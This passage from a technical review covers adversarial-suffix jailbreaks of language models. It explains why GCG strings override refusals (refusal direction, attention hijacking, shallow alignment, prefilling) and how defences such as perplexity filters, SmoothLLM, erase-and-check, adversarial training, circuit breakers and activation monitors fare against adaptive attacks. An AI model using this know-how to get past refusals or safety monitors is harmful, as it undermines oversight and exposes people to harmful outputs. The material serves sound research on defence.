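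|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

Each number is the change in the log-odds of success when that measure rises by one standard deviation and the other two are at their averages. A one-standard-deviation rise in push multiplies the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen2.5, since $e^{3.05} \approx 21$, and by about three on Llama 3.2.

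Push has the largest effect on every model except Vicuna, where connectivity matters more. The sideways shift has a small effect, positive on some models and negative on others. In regressions that used one measure at a time, a larger sideways shift went with more success on all four models, probably in part because strings that push hard also tend to move the activation sideways.

Connectivity alone predicted success only on Vicuna, but when the regression also included push, connectivity had a clear negative effect on Qwen2.5 and Llama 2 as well. This may be because success depends mainly on where the activation ends up. A push of 3 takes a request with a connectivity of 4 down to 1, but takes one with a connectivity of 6 only to 3. For a given push, requests that start further along the refusal direction would then be harder to unlock.

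A string that worked on one request was only slightly more likely to work on another with a similar meaning. Ball and colleagues measured similarity in two ways, using the models' own activations and a separate model that compares sentences. Similarity alone explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success. The three measures, with their interactions, explained between 19.4% on Llama 3.2 and 68.8% on Qwen2.5.

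The team also tried strings from Llama 3.2 on Qwen2.5 and strings from Qwen2.5 on Llama 3.2. The strings from Llama 3.2, which was harder to attack, transferred better. Connectivity and push predicted their success on Qwen2.5 much as they had for Qwen2.5's own strings. So few Qwen2.5 strings worked on Llama 3.2 that the regression found no significant effects. The difference in transfer fits the wider evidence that success depends heavily on how hard the receiving model is to attack.

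### From prediction to intervention

A strong correlation between push and success doesn't show that push causes success. Push is measured after the model has processed the string and immediately before it answers, so almost anything that leads the model to comply would probably show up as a push by then.

Ball and colleagues therefore ran two intervention experiments. In the first, they had Vicuna rewrite each request ten times and checked whether versions with lower refusal connectivity were easier to jailbreak. They were, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen2.5 and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. The rewriting could also introduce a hypothetical scenario, which might make a model more likely to answer for reasons unrelated to refusal connectivity.

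The other experiment changed GCG's loss to reward strings with a larger push or a larger sideways shift. It used 20 requests on Llama 3.2 and tested six weights for each reward. The best weight for push raised success from 1.38% to 2.14% of 40,000 pairs, and the best weight for sideways shift raised it from 1.45% to 2.65% of 2,000 pairs. Heavy weights on either reward made the strings worse than ordinary GCG's.

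These gains support a causal role for push, but they are small, and choosing the best of six weights slightly inflates them. The much larger gains that Huang and colleagues got by suppressing the refusal direction are stronger evidence, but their search also used a different target, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to suppressing the direction.

### Strings made for one request that work on many

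Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, started from the fact that GCG strings differ greatly in how many requests they work on. They collected 1,200 strings for Gemma 2 2B, each made for a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful requests. Most of the strings worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

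The search did not use the other requests, so a string's universality is a by-product. The 1,200 strings came from 300 searches and include strings from intermediate steps, so they represent fewer than 1,200 independent attempts.

Many of the strings also made prefilled attacks more successful than a row of exclamation marks did. In prefilling, the team wrote the opening words of a compliant answer for the model and let it continue. The improvement was another by-product, because GCG optimizes a string only to make those opening words likely, and prefilling already supplies them.

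### The route from the string to the answer

Only attention can carry information from one token to another, so the string must affect the answer through it. Ben-Tov and colleagues used a technique called attention knockout to find which attention connections matter. In 1,000 successful attacks, they blocked attention between the string and one group of later tokens at every layer, then checked whether the attack still worked.

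Blocking attention from the template's closing tokens to the string made almost every attack fail. Blocking attention from the opening words of the answer to the string only occasionally made a difference. The refusals in the first case are unsurprising, since the template tokens were then in much the same state as if the string weren't there. It is more informative that these attacks failed even though the answer's own tokens could still attend to the string directly.

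The template tokens pass on something from the string that affects the answer beyond its first few words, so their role is not limited to producing the word "Sure". The team tested this by repeating the knockout on answers prefilled with a compliant opening. Blocking the same route still defeated more than 60% of attacks for most strings.

Knockout shows that the route is necessary. To test whether it is also sufficient, Ben-Tov and colleagues used patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. They matched 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same requests. They ran each failed attack again, but replaced what attention delivered to the template tokens with the values from its successful match. Most of the failed attacks then worked. Extending the replacement to the first few words of the answer helped only slightly more.

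The copied values include all the information that had reached the template tokens, including information from the request. Patching therefore locates the effect at the template tokens but doesn't prove by itself that the string produced all of it. The patching and knockout results together make the string the likely source.

### How much of the attention output comes from the string

Ben-Tov and colleagues then measured how much each part of the prompt contributes at the last template token. At a given layer, let $\mathbf{y}$ be the total that attention adds to the activation there, and $\mathbf{y}_T$ the portion that comes from a group of tokens $T$. The group's dominance score is

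$$D_T = \frac{\mathbf{y}_T \cdot \mathbf{y}}{\|\mathbf{y}\|^2}$$

The scores of all the groups add up to one. For example, if the string contributes (3, 1), the request (0, 1) and the template (1, 0), the total is (4, 2), whose squared length is 20. The string's score is then (3 × 4 + 1 × 2) / 20 = 0.7, the request's is 0.1 and the template's is 0.2.

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG strings with random words, ordinary sentences, instructions about style and hand-written jailbreaks that order the model to agree. Across 30 harmful requests, GCG strings scored more than 1.5 times as high as any other kind. In one example, the request's share began to fade in the early layers, while the string came to dominate the later ones. They call this hijacking.

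Strings that work on more requests tend to have higher dominance scores. Across 350 strings on Gemma 2, the rank correlation between a string's average dominance score at layer 20 and the share of requests on which it worked was 0.55, where 1 would mean that the two measures rank the strings identically. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the highest correlation at any layer was 0.62. Both correlations are moderate, so many strings with a high score still work on few requests.

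The pattern also held when the team counted only attempts that the model had refused. A string that works on many requests therefore scores high even on a request where it fails, so the score isn't simply a sign that the model is about to comply. Suffix push would be a more convincing explanation if it had passed a similar test.

### Strengthening and weakening the route

Ben-Tov and colleagues used two interventions to test whether hijacking causes universality. In one, they changed the search so that it also rewarded attention from the template tokens to the string. Each search still used one request. The table shows the average share of new requests on which the resulting strings worked:

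| Model | Ordinary GCG | With more attention to the string |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.2% | 20.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% |

The strings became clearly more universal on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The gain on Qwen2.5 is small enough to be chance.

The other intervention weakened the route while the model was running. For every prompt, the team ranked the attention links from the user's message to the template tokens by weight and cut the top 1% to a tenth of their strength. This doesn't require knowing which part of the message is the string. Attack success fell from 60.0% to 9.3% on Gemma 2, 16.3% on Qwen2.5 and 23.7% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most 2.2 percentage points.

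The starting success rate was 60% because the team chose 1,500 prompts for each model so that 60% had succeeded, 20% had failed and 20% were borderline. It therefore doesn't measure how often GCG works. With the suppression, the rate fell by at least 60% on every model. Harmless answers changed little, so the suppression didn't work just by stopping the model from processing its prompt.

These interventions are stronger causal evidence for hijacking than Ball and colleagues' experiments are for suffix push. However, the suppression acts on all strong links from the message, including any from the request, so it shows that the attacks depend on a few strong links to the template tokens. That is a slightly broader finding than that they depend on the string's dominance.

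### One process or two?

The two accounts could describe different stages of one process. The string draws the template tokens' attention away from the request, so those tokens take in less of the harmful content. The activation then has a smaller component along the refusal direction, and the model begins to comply. Its answer can still be relevant because the answer's tokens can attend to the request directly.

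The best direct evidence for this sequence comes from a single string that Arditi and colleagues traced in Qwen 1.8B. The heads that normally add most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the string. Neither of the larger studies measured both effects. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much the string contributes, but left open how this relates to earlier work on directions.

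Some strings might also push the activation away from refusal without hiding the request, because a string that dominates attention could carry its own signal against refusal. The harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues describe offers a way to distinguish these strings from ones that hide the request. With these strings in place, the model would still represent the request as harmful even though the refusal was blocked.

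A more decisive experiment would let the string hijack attention, then restore the activation's original component along the refusal direction. If the model refused again, that would mean hijacking works mainly through that direction. If it still complied, hijacking must also have some other effect. Researchers would also need to repeat the test on larger models, since these studies traced strings only in models with at most 13 billion parameters.

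### Searching for strings through the activations

If refusal depends on activations, a search could aim at them directly and ignore the wording of the answer. Cakar and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 7B. They kept GCG's method of swapping tokens but replaced its loss with one that measures how far activations lie along the refusal direction. Different versions covered one layer or all of them, and one token or all of them. Each version produced one string, with the same number of steps and the same test requests as the team's ordinary GCG run:

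| What the search minimised | Phrase list | Llama Guard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCG loss | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusal direction at one layer and token | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| One layer, all tokens | 81% | 3% | 1% |
| All layers, one token | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| All layers, all tokens | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| No string, direction removed directly | 98% | 54% | 62% |

Cakar and colleagues suggest that refusal is spread across the model, because the broadest version scored highest on the phrase list. They add that a broader loss may instead give the search more to work with. The HarmBench classifier's results give little support to either idea, since it scored that version at 1%, below the narrowest one. There was only one string per version, so differences of a few points mean little.

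The strings removed refusal phrases nearly as well as deleting the direction did, but the last row shows that they almost never produced harmful answers. This may be partly because 200 steps is a short search. The strings may also have disrupted the answers in other ways while lowering the activation's component along the refusal direction.

Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, asked more generally whether a string can have the same effect as a vector added to the activations. He added a vector at the template's closing tokens and recorded the activations it produced. He then used GCG to search for a string that would produce the same activations without the vector.

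This worked well for a harmless behaviour, answering English requests in German. Adding the vector to Gemma 2 2B produced German answers to 90% of 30 requests, compared with 86.7% for the strings and 36.7% for ordinary GCG with a German opening as its target. Akar also reversed the process by averaging the changes the strings caused and adding the result as a vector, which produced German 80% of the time.

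Refusal was harder to control. On 22 harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier judged Gemma 2's answers harmful 50% of the time with the vector against refusal added, 27.3% with the new strings, and 13.6% with ordinary GCG. On Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary GCG did better than the new strings, with 50.0% against 40.9%. Because there were so few requests, these gaps represent only three more successes for the new strings on Gemma 2 and two fewer on Qwen3-1.7B.

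The loss fell about as far for refusal as for German. Matching the activations at the template tokens evidently changes the language of the answer but does not guarantee compliance. One reason is that the vector itself worked only half the time. Akar added it at four layers and only at the template tokens, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer and token, including those of the answer. Some refusals may therefore form, or return, after the answer has begun.

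### How deep refusal goes

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer an influential explanation of why adversarial strings work. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they argue that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. If so, a string only has to stop the model from opening with its usual refusal, and the rest of the answer follows almost as it would in a model without refusal training.

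To measure this, the team took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers already written. At each token of the answer, they compared the next-token probabilities of a chat model, $p$, with those of its base model, $q$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the chat model and the base model assign the same probabilities. Suppose there are only two tokens. If the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 while the base model gives 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 2.2. If the chat model gives 0.6 and 0.4 while the base model gives 0.5 and 0.5, it is only 0.02. In both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

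Qi and colleagues think ordinary training methods lead to this result. People who write example answers don't usually begin one with harmful instructions and then refuse. During preference training, a model that already opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful beginning, so it gets little practice recovering from one.

Changing the opening of a model's answer can make harmful answers much more or much less common. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but to only 2.1% when its answers had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The chat version normally gave none, but when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, this rose to 57.0%. The model still didn't continue harmfully in the other 43% of cases, so its refusal training must have had some effect beyond the opening.

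The team then trained Llama 2 further on 256 harmful requests, using examples that start with part of a harmful answer and switch to a refusal. These are the attack success rates before and after:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |

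GCG became much less successful, as the shallow account predicts, but it lost less of its effectiveness than prefilling did, so the strings must sometimes do more than change the opening of the answer. Ben-Tov and colleagues likewise found that GCG strings help even when the answer already begins with agreement. The training also included ordinary refusals about half the time, so part of the improvement may come from the additional refusal training.

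Partway through a harmful answer, a model may also have the information it needs to refuse but not use it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the template tokens that normally open the model's turn into the middle of answers, and reports that activations at these tokens separated harmful from harmless answers more clearly the further the answer had gone. Activations at the answer's last token gave a much weaker signal. The model seems to gather evidence of harm at the template tokens wherever they appear, which would make them an effective place for a string to interfere.

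Shallow refusal is also avoidable. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the conversation and a decision before it answers. The divergence this training causes is spread over the assessment and peaks near the decision, instead of being concentrated in the first few tokens. A search that targets only the opening of the answer would then be targeting less important tokens, although an attacker could target the decision instead.

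## How filters and robustness training hold up

Most defences stop adversarial strings that their designers have already seen. An adaptive attack is a harder test, because the attacker knows how the defence works and runs a new search against it. Many published defences that stopped known strings have failed against adaptive attacks.

A company can put a filter in front of a model it hosts, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter. Robustness training changes the weights, so downloaded copies keep its protection unless someone fine-tunes it away.

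### Perplexity filters

GCG's strings look like gibberish, and a filter can look for gibberish. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, it is

$$\text{PPL}(x_{1:n}) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Ordinary sentences have low perplexity because each word makes certain next words likely. GCG picks tokens for their effect on the answer, so the model usually gives them low probabilities. If each token has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the string's perplexity is 10,000.

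A fluent request can partly hide a short adversarial string from a filter that measures the perplexity of the whole prompt. If a prompt has 60 ordinary tokens, each with probability 1 in 20, and 20 string tokens, each with probability 1 in 10,000, its perplexity is only about 95. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short stretches separately, so a stretch inside the string still scores 10,000.

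Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, ran the first broad test of perplexity filters against GCG. They set the threshold just high enough to let through every AdvBench request that had no adversarial string attached. On five open models, a filter that scored the whole prompt caught at least 99% of the strings, and one that scored windows of ten tokens caught all of them. But the windowed filter also flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions on average, and 16% when Guanaco computed the perplexity. Jain and colleagues considered this too many for a filter that rejects prompts outright, and suggested passing suspicious prompts to another defence.

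They then added a penalty for high perplexity to GCG's loss. With a moderate penalty, the strings nearly always passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one, and the attack worked hardly better than no string at all. Ten-token strings did somewhat better, with 32% passing. The team concluded that the search couldn't find strings that both kept perplexity low and overrode refusals, but warned that better searches might.

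### A filter based on pairs of tokens

Better adaptive attacks arrived within about a year. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, wanted to compare attacks under limits on both fluency and computation. Their filter needs no neural network. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of text, and estimates the probability of token $b$ after token $a$ as

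$$P(b \mid a) = \frac{C(a,b)}{C(a)}$$

where $C$ is a count. Adding one to each count stops unseen pairs from having a probability of zero. The filter computes perplexity over windows of eight tokens, with a threshold that 99.9% of ordinary text passes.

This filter reduced ordinary GCG's success rate to about zero. Boreiko and colleagues then restricted the search to candidates that the filter would accept. Averaged over ten models, this version succeeded on 24% of requests, compared with 28% for ordinary GCG with no filter. The drop was larger on Llama 2 7B, from 36% to 24%. The success rate of PRS, a gradient-free random search that puts the request inside a fixed template, fell only from 89% to 82%.

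In a smaller test on Llama 2 7B, PRS succeeded 90% of the time without a filter and 62% with either the pair-counting filter or a windowed filter that used Llama 2's own probabilities. The median attack took about 1.5 times as many operations with the first filter and nearly seven times as many with the second. Boreiko and colleagues think the second filter gives a false sense of security, because attackers with enough computing power succeed just as often against it as against the first. Still, the added computation is a real obstacle for attackers with limited computing power.

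A stricter threshold gives more protection. When the filter rejected 5% of ordinary text, the success rate of PRS rarely exceeded 25% on Llama 2 7B. Even the lenient threshold rejected 29.0% of 300 test requests in German, 37.7% in French and 68.7% in Finnish, compared with 0.3% in English and none in Chinese. A company with Finnish users would have to collect different counts before using it.

### Rewriting the prompt

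A defence can also reword the prompt to disrupt the adversarial string. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before it reached the target model. The attack's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as with no string. On Guanaco it fell from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% with no string. Paraphrasing lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 10% to 15%. The team also showed that an attacker with the paraphraser's weights can find text that makes it reproduce a chosen ten-token string, though they tested this on only one example and didn't attack a whole system.

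Splitting tokens into smaller pieces disturbed ordinary answers less but was a weaker defence. It cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but it also raised the share of harmful requests that Vicuna answered without an adversarial string from 6% to 11%. Refusal training evidently works less well on text split into unusual tokens.

### Random changes and a vote

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a defense that makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, a judge marks each answer as harmful or safe, and the system returns one of the answers from the majority. The method relies on GCG's strings being fragile. A few wrong letters usually disable the string, but the model can still read the request.

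Suppose there are nine copies, and each independently has a 0.8 chance of disabling the string. The majority is safe if at least five copies are:

$$\sum_{t=5}^{9}\binom{9}{t}\,0.8^{t}\,0.2^{9-t} \approx 0.98$$

The vote therefore raises the chance of safety from 80% to 98%. It helps less when a string works on more of the copies. If each copy has a 60% chance of being safe, the majority is safe 73% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is safe only 27% of the time, which is worse than using a single copy. Averages can mislead too. If half of an attacker's strings fail on every copy and the other half fail on 60% of copies, the average failure rate is still 80%, but the vote succeeds only 87% of the time.

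With more than six copies of the prompt and random character swaps, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from about 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. Two copies with 10% of characters changed cut it to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. Robust settings reduced accuracy somewhat. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls this trade-off unfavourable and proposes changing the prompt in ways that keep its meaning.

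Robey and colleagues point out that a GCG run uses about 256,000 queries, while their defence needs at most about 20. But the defence has to run on every message from every user, while an attacker runs GCG only once for each string.

#### The guarantee and its assumption

SmoothLLM comes with a mathematical guarantee, which assumes that a string always fails once $k$ or more of its characters change. The chance that a copy is safe is then the chance that enough of the random changes land in the string. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption with GCG on Llama 2 and Vicuna. Success didn't drop to zero at any particular number of changes. It fell along a curve, which for swaps on Llama 2 was roughly

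$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

At six changes, about 4% of attacks still worked, and the curve levels off at 1.3%.

They therefore allow a string to survive $k$ or more changes with a probability of up to $\varepsilon$. If $X$ is the number of changes that land in the string, the chance $\alpha$ that one copy is safe satisfies

$$\alpha \geq (1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr[X \geq k]$$

The changes fall at random, so $X$ follows the hypergeometric distribution. If 24 of 240 characters change and the string makes up 100 of the 240, $X$ averages about ten and is very likely to reach six.

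The new guarantee is more realistic but weaker, because $\varepsilon$ comes from strings that someone has already tested. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence. A search that favoured strings that still work after perturbation could produce ones for which the measured $\varepsilon$ is far too low. Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive version of GCG, and its strings were no stronger than ordinary ones. However, they optimised those strings on a smooth approximation of the defence, so the result may reflect a poor approximation. SmoothLLM clearly stops known GCG strings, but how much harder it makes finding new ones is still an open question.

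### What erase-and-check certifies

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) offer a guarantee that holds however the attacker searches. Their method, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens. If the filter labels any version harmful, the system rejects the prompt.

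Suppose the filter recognises "Write a poem about tea" as forbidden, and an attacker adds 12 tokens of gibberish. After 12 deletions, the filter sees exactly the original request and flags it. For a request $r$, a suffix $s$ of at most $d$ tokens, the filter $F$ and the full procedure $E$, this gives

$$\Pr[E(r+s)=\text{harmful}] \geq \Pr[F(r)=\text{harmful}]$$

Kumar and colleagues could certify the system by measuring only how often its filter detected harmful requests without adversarial strings. A filter based on Llama 2 detected 92% of AdvBench's requests. A small classifier, DistilBERT, detected all 120 test requests after training on others from the same benchmark. No adversarial suffix within the length limit can lower these rates.

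The certificate doesn't cover longer suffixes, reworded requests or requests that the filter fails to recognise even without a suffix. The perfect score therefore applies to AdvBench-style requests, and the classifier might do worse on others. The proof also assumes that the suffix adds tokens after the request without changing the request's own tokens. If the tokeniser merges the end of the request and the start of the suffix into one token, deleting tokens may not recover the request exactly.

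Protecting against strings in other positions requires many more checks. For a 40-token prompt and $d = 20$, a suffix requires 21 checks, but a block of tokens that could be anywhere requires up to about 800. If the attacker can scatter just six tokens through the prompt, the number rises to about 4.6 million. In tests with DistilBERT, checking a prompt took at most 0.3 seconds for blocks of up to 30 tokens and 28 seconds for six scattered tokens.

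More checks also mean more chances to reject a harmless prompt by mistake. With suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the Llama 2 filter still labelled 97% of harmless prompts correctly and DistilBERT 98%. DistilBERT lost less accuracy as the number of checks grew, probably because its training included fragments of harmless prompts.

Kumar and colleagues also tested faster versions that check only some of the shortened prompts. One detected over 94% of prompts with GCG strings of up to 20 tokens, while the classifier alone failed completely on them. These versions have no certificate, and the test strings came from a search against the classifier alone, so a search against the whole procedure might find strings that evade detection more often.

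### Training on adversarial strings

Adversarial training teaches a model to refuse even when it is under attack. For each harmful request, a search finds a string that gets the current model to comply, and training then makes a refusal more likely when that string is present. A second part of the loss rewards good answers to ordinary requests, because the model could otherwise learn to refuse everything.

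Training a model to resist GCG strings takes a lot of compute because the search can need thousands of model runs to find one string. In 2023, Jain and colleagues avoided this search by training on attack prompts written by people, but their model still complied with about 95% of requests that carried a GCG string. When they also trained it directly against harmful answers, it began to repeat the same token.

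Fu and colleagues used GCG itself, with strings of 5 to 50 tokens, and argued that training on short strings protects against much longer ones. Their theory limits the error of a simplified model by

$$O(D) + O\!\left(\frac{D^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

where $D$ is the size of each input, $N$ is the length of the original prompt, and the two $M$ terms are the lengths of the strings in the attack and in training. Only the last term depends on the strings. It stays the same if the attack's length grows with the square of the training length, so 20-token training would face a 400-token attack about as well as 5-token training faces one of 25 tokens.

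That is only an upper limit for the simplified model, and the experiments support a more modest claim. In all five chat models tested, training with 20-token strings reduced attack success by at least 30% for strings of up to 120 tokens, but nobody tested strings of 400 tokens. The searches for 120-token strings may also have been too short to find the best ones, because GCG has often used extra length poorly.

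The protection partly extended to other attacks. Training on 20-token adversarial strings cut the success rate of PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request, from 84% to 42% on Vicuna and from 71% to 25% on Qwen2.5. Longer training strings didn't help further, so the square-root rule seems to have little bearing on attacks that don't use adversarial strings. The success rate of DeepInception, which wraps a request in a story, fell to zero on both models.

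Training with 20-token strings took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50 tokens. Afterwards, the models gave worse answers to ordinary prompts. Fu and colleagues call the loss acceptable because the answers were still about as good as those of Davinci003, but that is an old OpenAI model and a weak baseline.

These tests are more convincing than tests on old strings because GCG could use the trained model's own gradients. Adversarial training therefore makes a new GCG search harder, though not impossible.

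### Training on embeddings

Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, cut the cost of training by attacking embeddings instead of tokens. The developer shifts the embedding of each token in the request by at most a fixed distance $\epsilon$, in whatever direction makes the harmful answer $y$ most likely:

$$\delta^\star = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\| \leq \epsilon} \log p(y \mid u + \delta)$$

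Here $u$ stands for the request's embeddings and $\delta$ for the shifts. Training then makes a refusal more likely at the shifted embeddings. Gradients work well in this continuous space, so the method is orders of magnitude faster than searching for tokens. The resulting models also resisted attacks made of real tokens.

Training on shifted embeddings can help against adversarial strings, even though no user can type a shifted embedding, because swapping a token also moves an embedding. In the earlier example, the current token sat at (0, 0), A at (1, 0) and C at (3, 1). A shift of up to 1 can reach A but not C, which is about 3.2 away. Training with a larger $\epsilon$ therefore covers more of the swaps that a search could make.

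Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give a more formal explanation. They prove that, in a simplified model, the upper bound on errors under attack falls as $\epsilon$ grows. The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which describe how much the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. Very large and very small values both raise the bound, so Fu and Wang add a penalty that evens the values out. On six real models and six attacks, the penalty improved the balance between robustness and useful answers. Like the result on short strings, the proof covers only linear models.

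### Circuit breakers

Other defences work on the model's activations. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes training that scrambles the activations behind harmful answers while preserving those behind harmless ones. The training targets the harmful content, so in principle it works regardless of which string elicits that content. The success rate of GCG, run with full access to the weights, fell from 88.7% to 11.2% on one model and from 44.5% to 2.5% on another.

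The original evaluation also reported success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% for attacks on the embeddings. Within weeks, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) raised both to 100% with three simple changes to the attack. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) later reached 95% with a single set of embeddings that worked across many requests. Its attacks also bypassed models trained on attacks against their internal activations, and monitors that check activations for signs of harm.

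An attacker can use embeddings only by running the model directly, so these results matter mainly for open-weight models. They left open whether circuit breakers would hold against anything a user could type. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues) reported 100% success against circuit breakers on HarmBench with ordinary text. Circuit breakers remain a good defence against GCG in its usual form, but not against a determined attacker.

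### Detectors that read activations

JBShield checks a prompt's activations for two patterns, one associated with harmful content and one with jailbreaking, and flags the prompt if both are strong. Its designers tested it against versions of GCG adapted to the defence and reported a 0% attack success rate on Llama 3 8B. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) introduced a better-adapted search that succeeded against the detector 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations, and 53.4% of the time in the most successful one. Against the full system, which is also meant to correct the model's activations, the search succeeded 30.7% of the time. Recalibrating the detector with more examples didn't solve the problem.

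Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at several layers and tokens. The result is a list $z$ of 15 numbers. RTV compares it with typical lists from harmless and harmful prompts, using the Mahalanobis distance:

$$\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average list and $\Sigma$ describes how the numbers normally vary together. If two measurements nearly always rise and fall together, a prompt where one is high and the other low stands out, even if neither value is unusual by itself. Derya and Sunar found such inconsistencies between layers in prompts with adversarial strings. A randomly chosen attack prompt scored as more unusual than a randomly chosen normal one 99% of the time.

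When RTV's designers adapted the attack to their defence, it succeeded at most 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. They suggest that the attack is harder because the string must suppress refusal without leaving an abnormal pattern. The result is promising, but JBShield's designers also found no weakness when they tested their own defence, and monitors that apply the Mahalanobis distance to raw activations had already failed against adapted attacks. RTV therefore still needs to be tested by outside researchers who are trying to break it.

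Ben-Tov and colleagues' defense weakens the strongest attention links. It greatly reduced the success of attacks collected beforehand, but we can't infer from this how well it would work against a search designed to get around it.

### Twelve defences against adapted attacks

Nasr and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported success rates near zero. They tuned attacks to each defence, gave them plenty of computing power and checked the successes by hand:

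| Type of defence | Defence | Success of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Protective instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Protective instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Training | Circuit breakers | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | every case tested |
| Training | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
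| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |

The defences in the table can't be ranked, because some guard against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, and the tests differed. Meta-SecAlign had allowed 2% of the attacks in an earlier test with a fixed set, but Panfilov and colleagues' agent also defeated it, using strings found by gradient-based search.

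Most of the successes in the table came from methods that don't use gradients, so a defence could resist GCG fairly well and still fail against these other attacks. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on text still unreliable, although one reached 96% against RPO. More than 500 people took part in an online contest, and on a selected set of scenarios they collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the automated search.

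The team notes that training on a fixed collection of attacks has repeatedly failed in research on images, while training that searches for new attacks as the model changes has given real protection, though only against the kinds of attack it includes. That favours the methods of Fu and colleagues and of Xhonneux and colleagues. Those methods weren't among the 12, and neither were SmoothLLM, erase-and-check or perplexity filters.

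Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as part of a larger defence. Filters are easy to add, and they block attackers who only copy strings from the internet.

### How much a higher price is worth

Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that researchers should assume attackers have limited computation, because attacking text takes so much more of it than attacking images. By that standard, several defences have some value against new searches. Perplexity filters made one attack need 1.5 to 7 times as much computation and succeed less often, adversarial training lowered GCG's success on the trained model, and RTV's first test suggests that attacking it takes 13 times as much computation. The solid evidence for SmoothLLM and JBShield covers mainly known strings. No amount of computation produces a short suffix that gets past erase-and-check on a request its filter recognises.

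Nasr and colleagues reject limits on the attacker's compute when judging whether a defence works. In their view, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours isn't secure in the way that encryption is. The searches measured so far have needed much less compute than that. A 20-token search on Llama 2 7B took Mu and colleagues 18 minutes on average, and a search 13 times as long would take about four hours. If the resulting string works on many requests, the attacker has to run the search only once.
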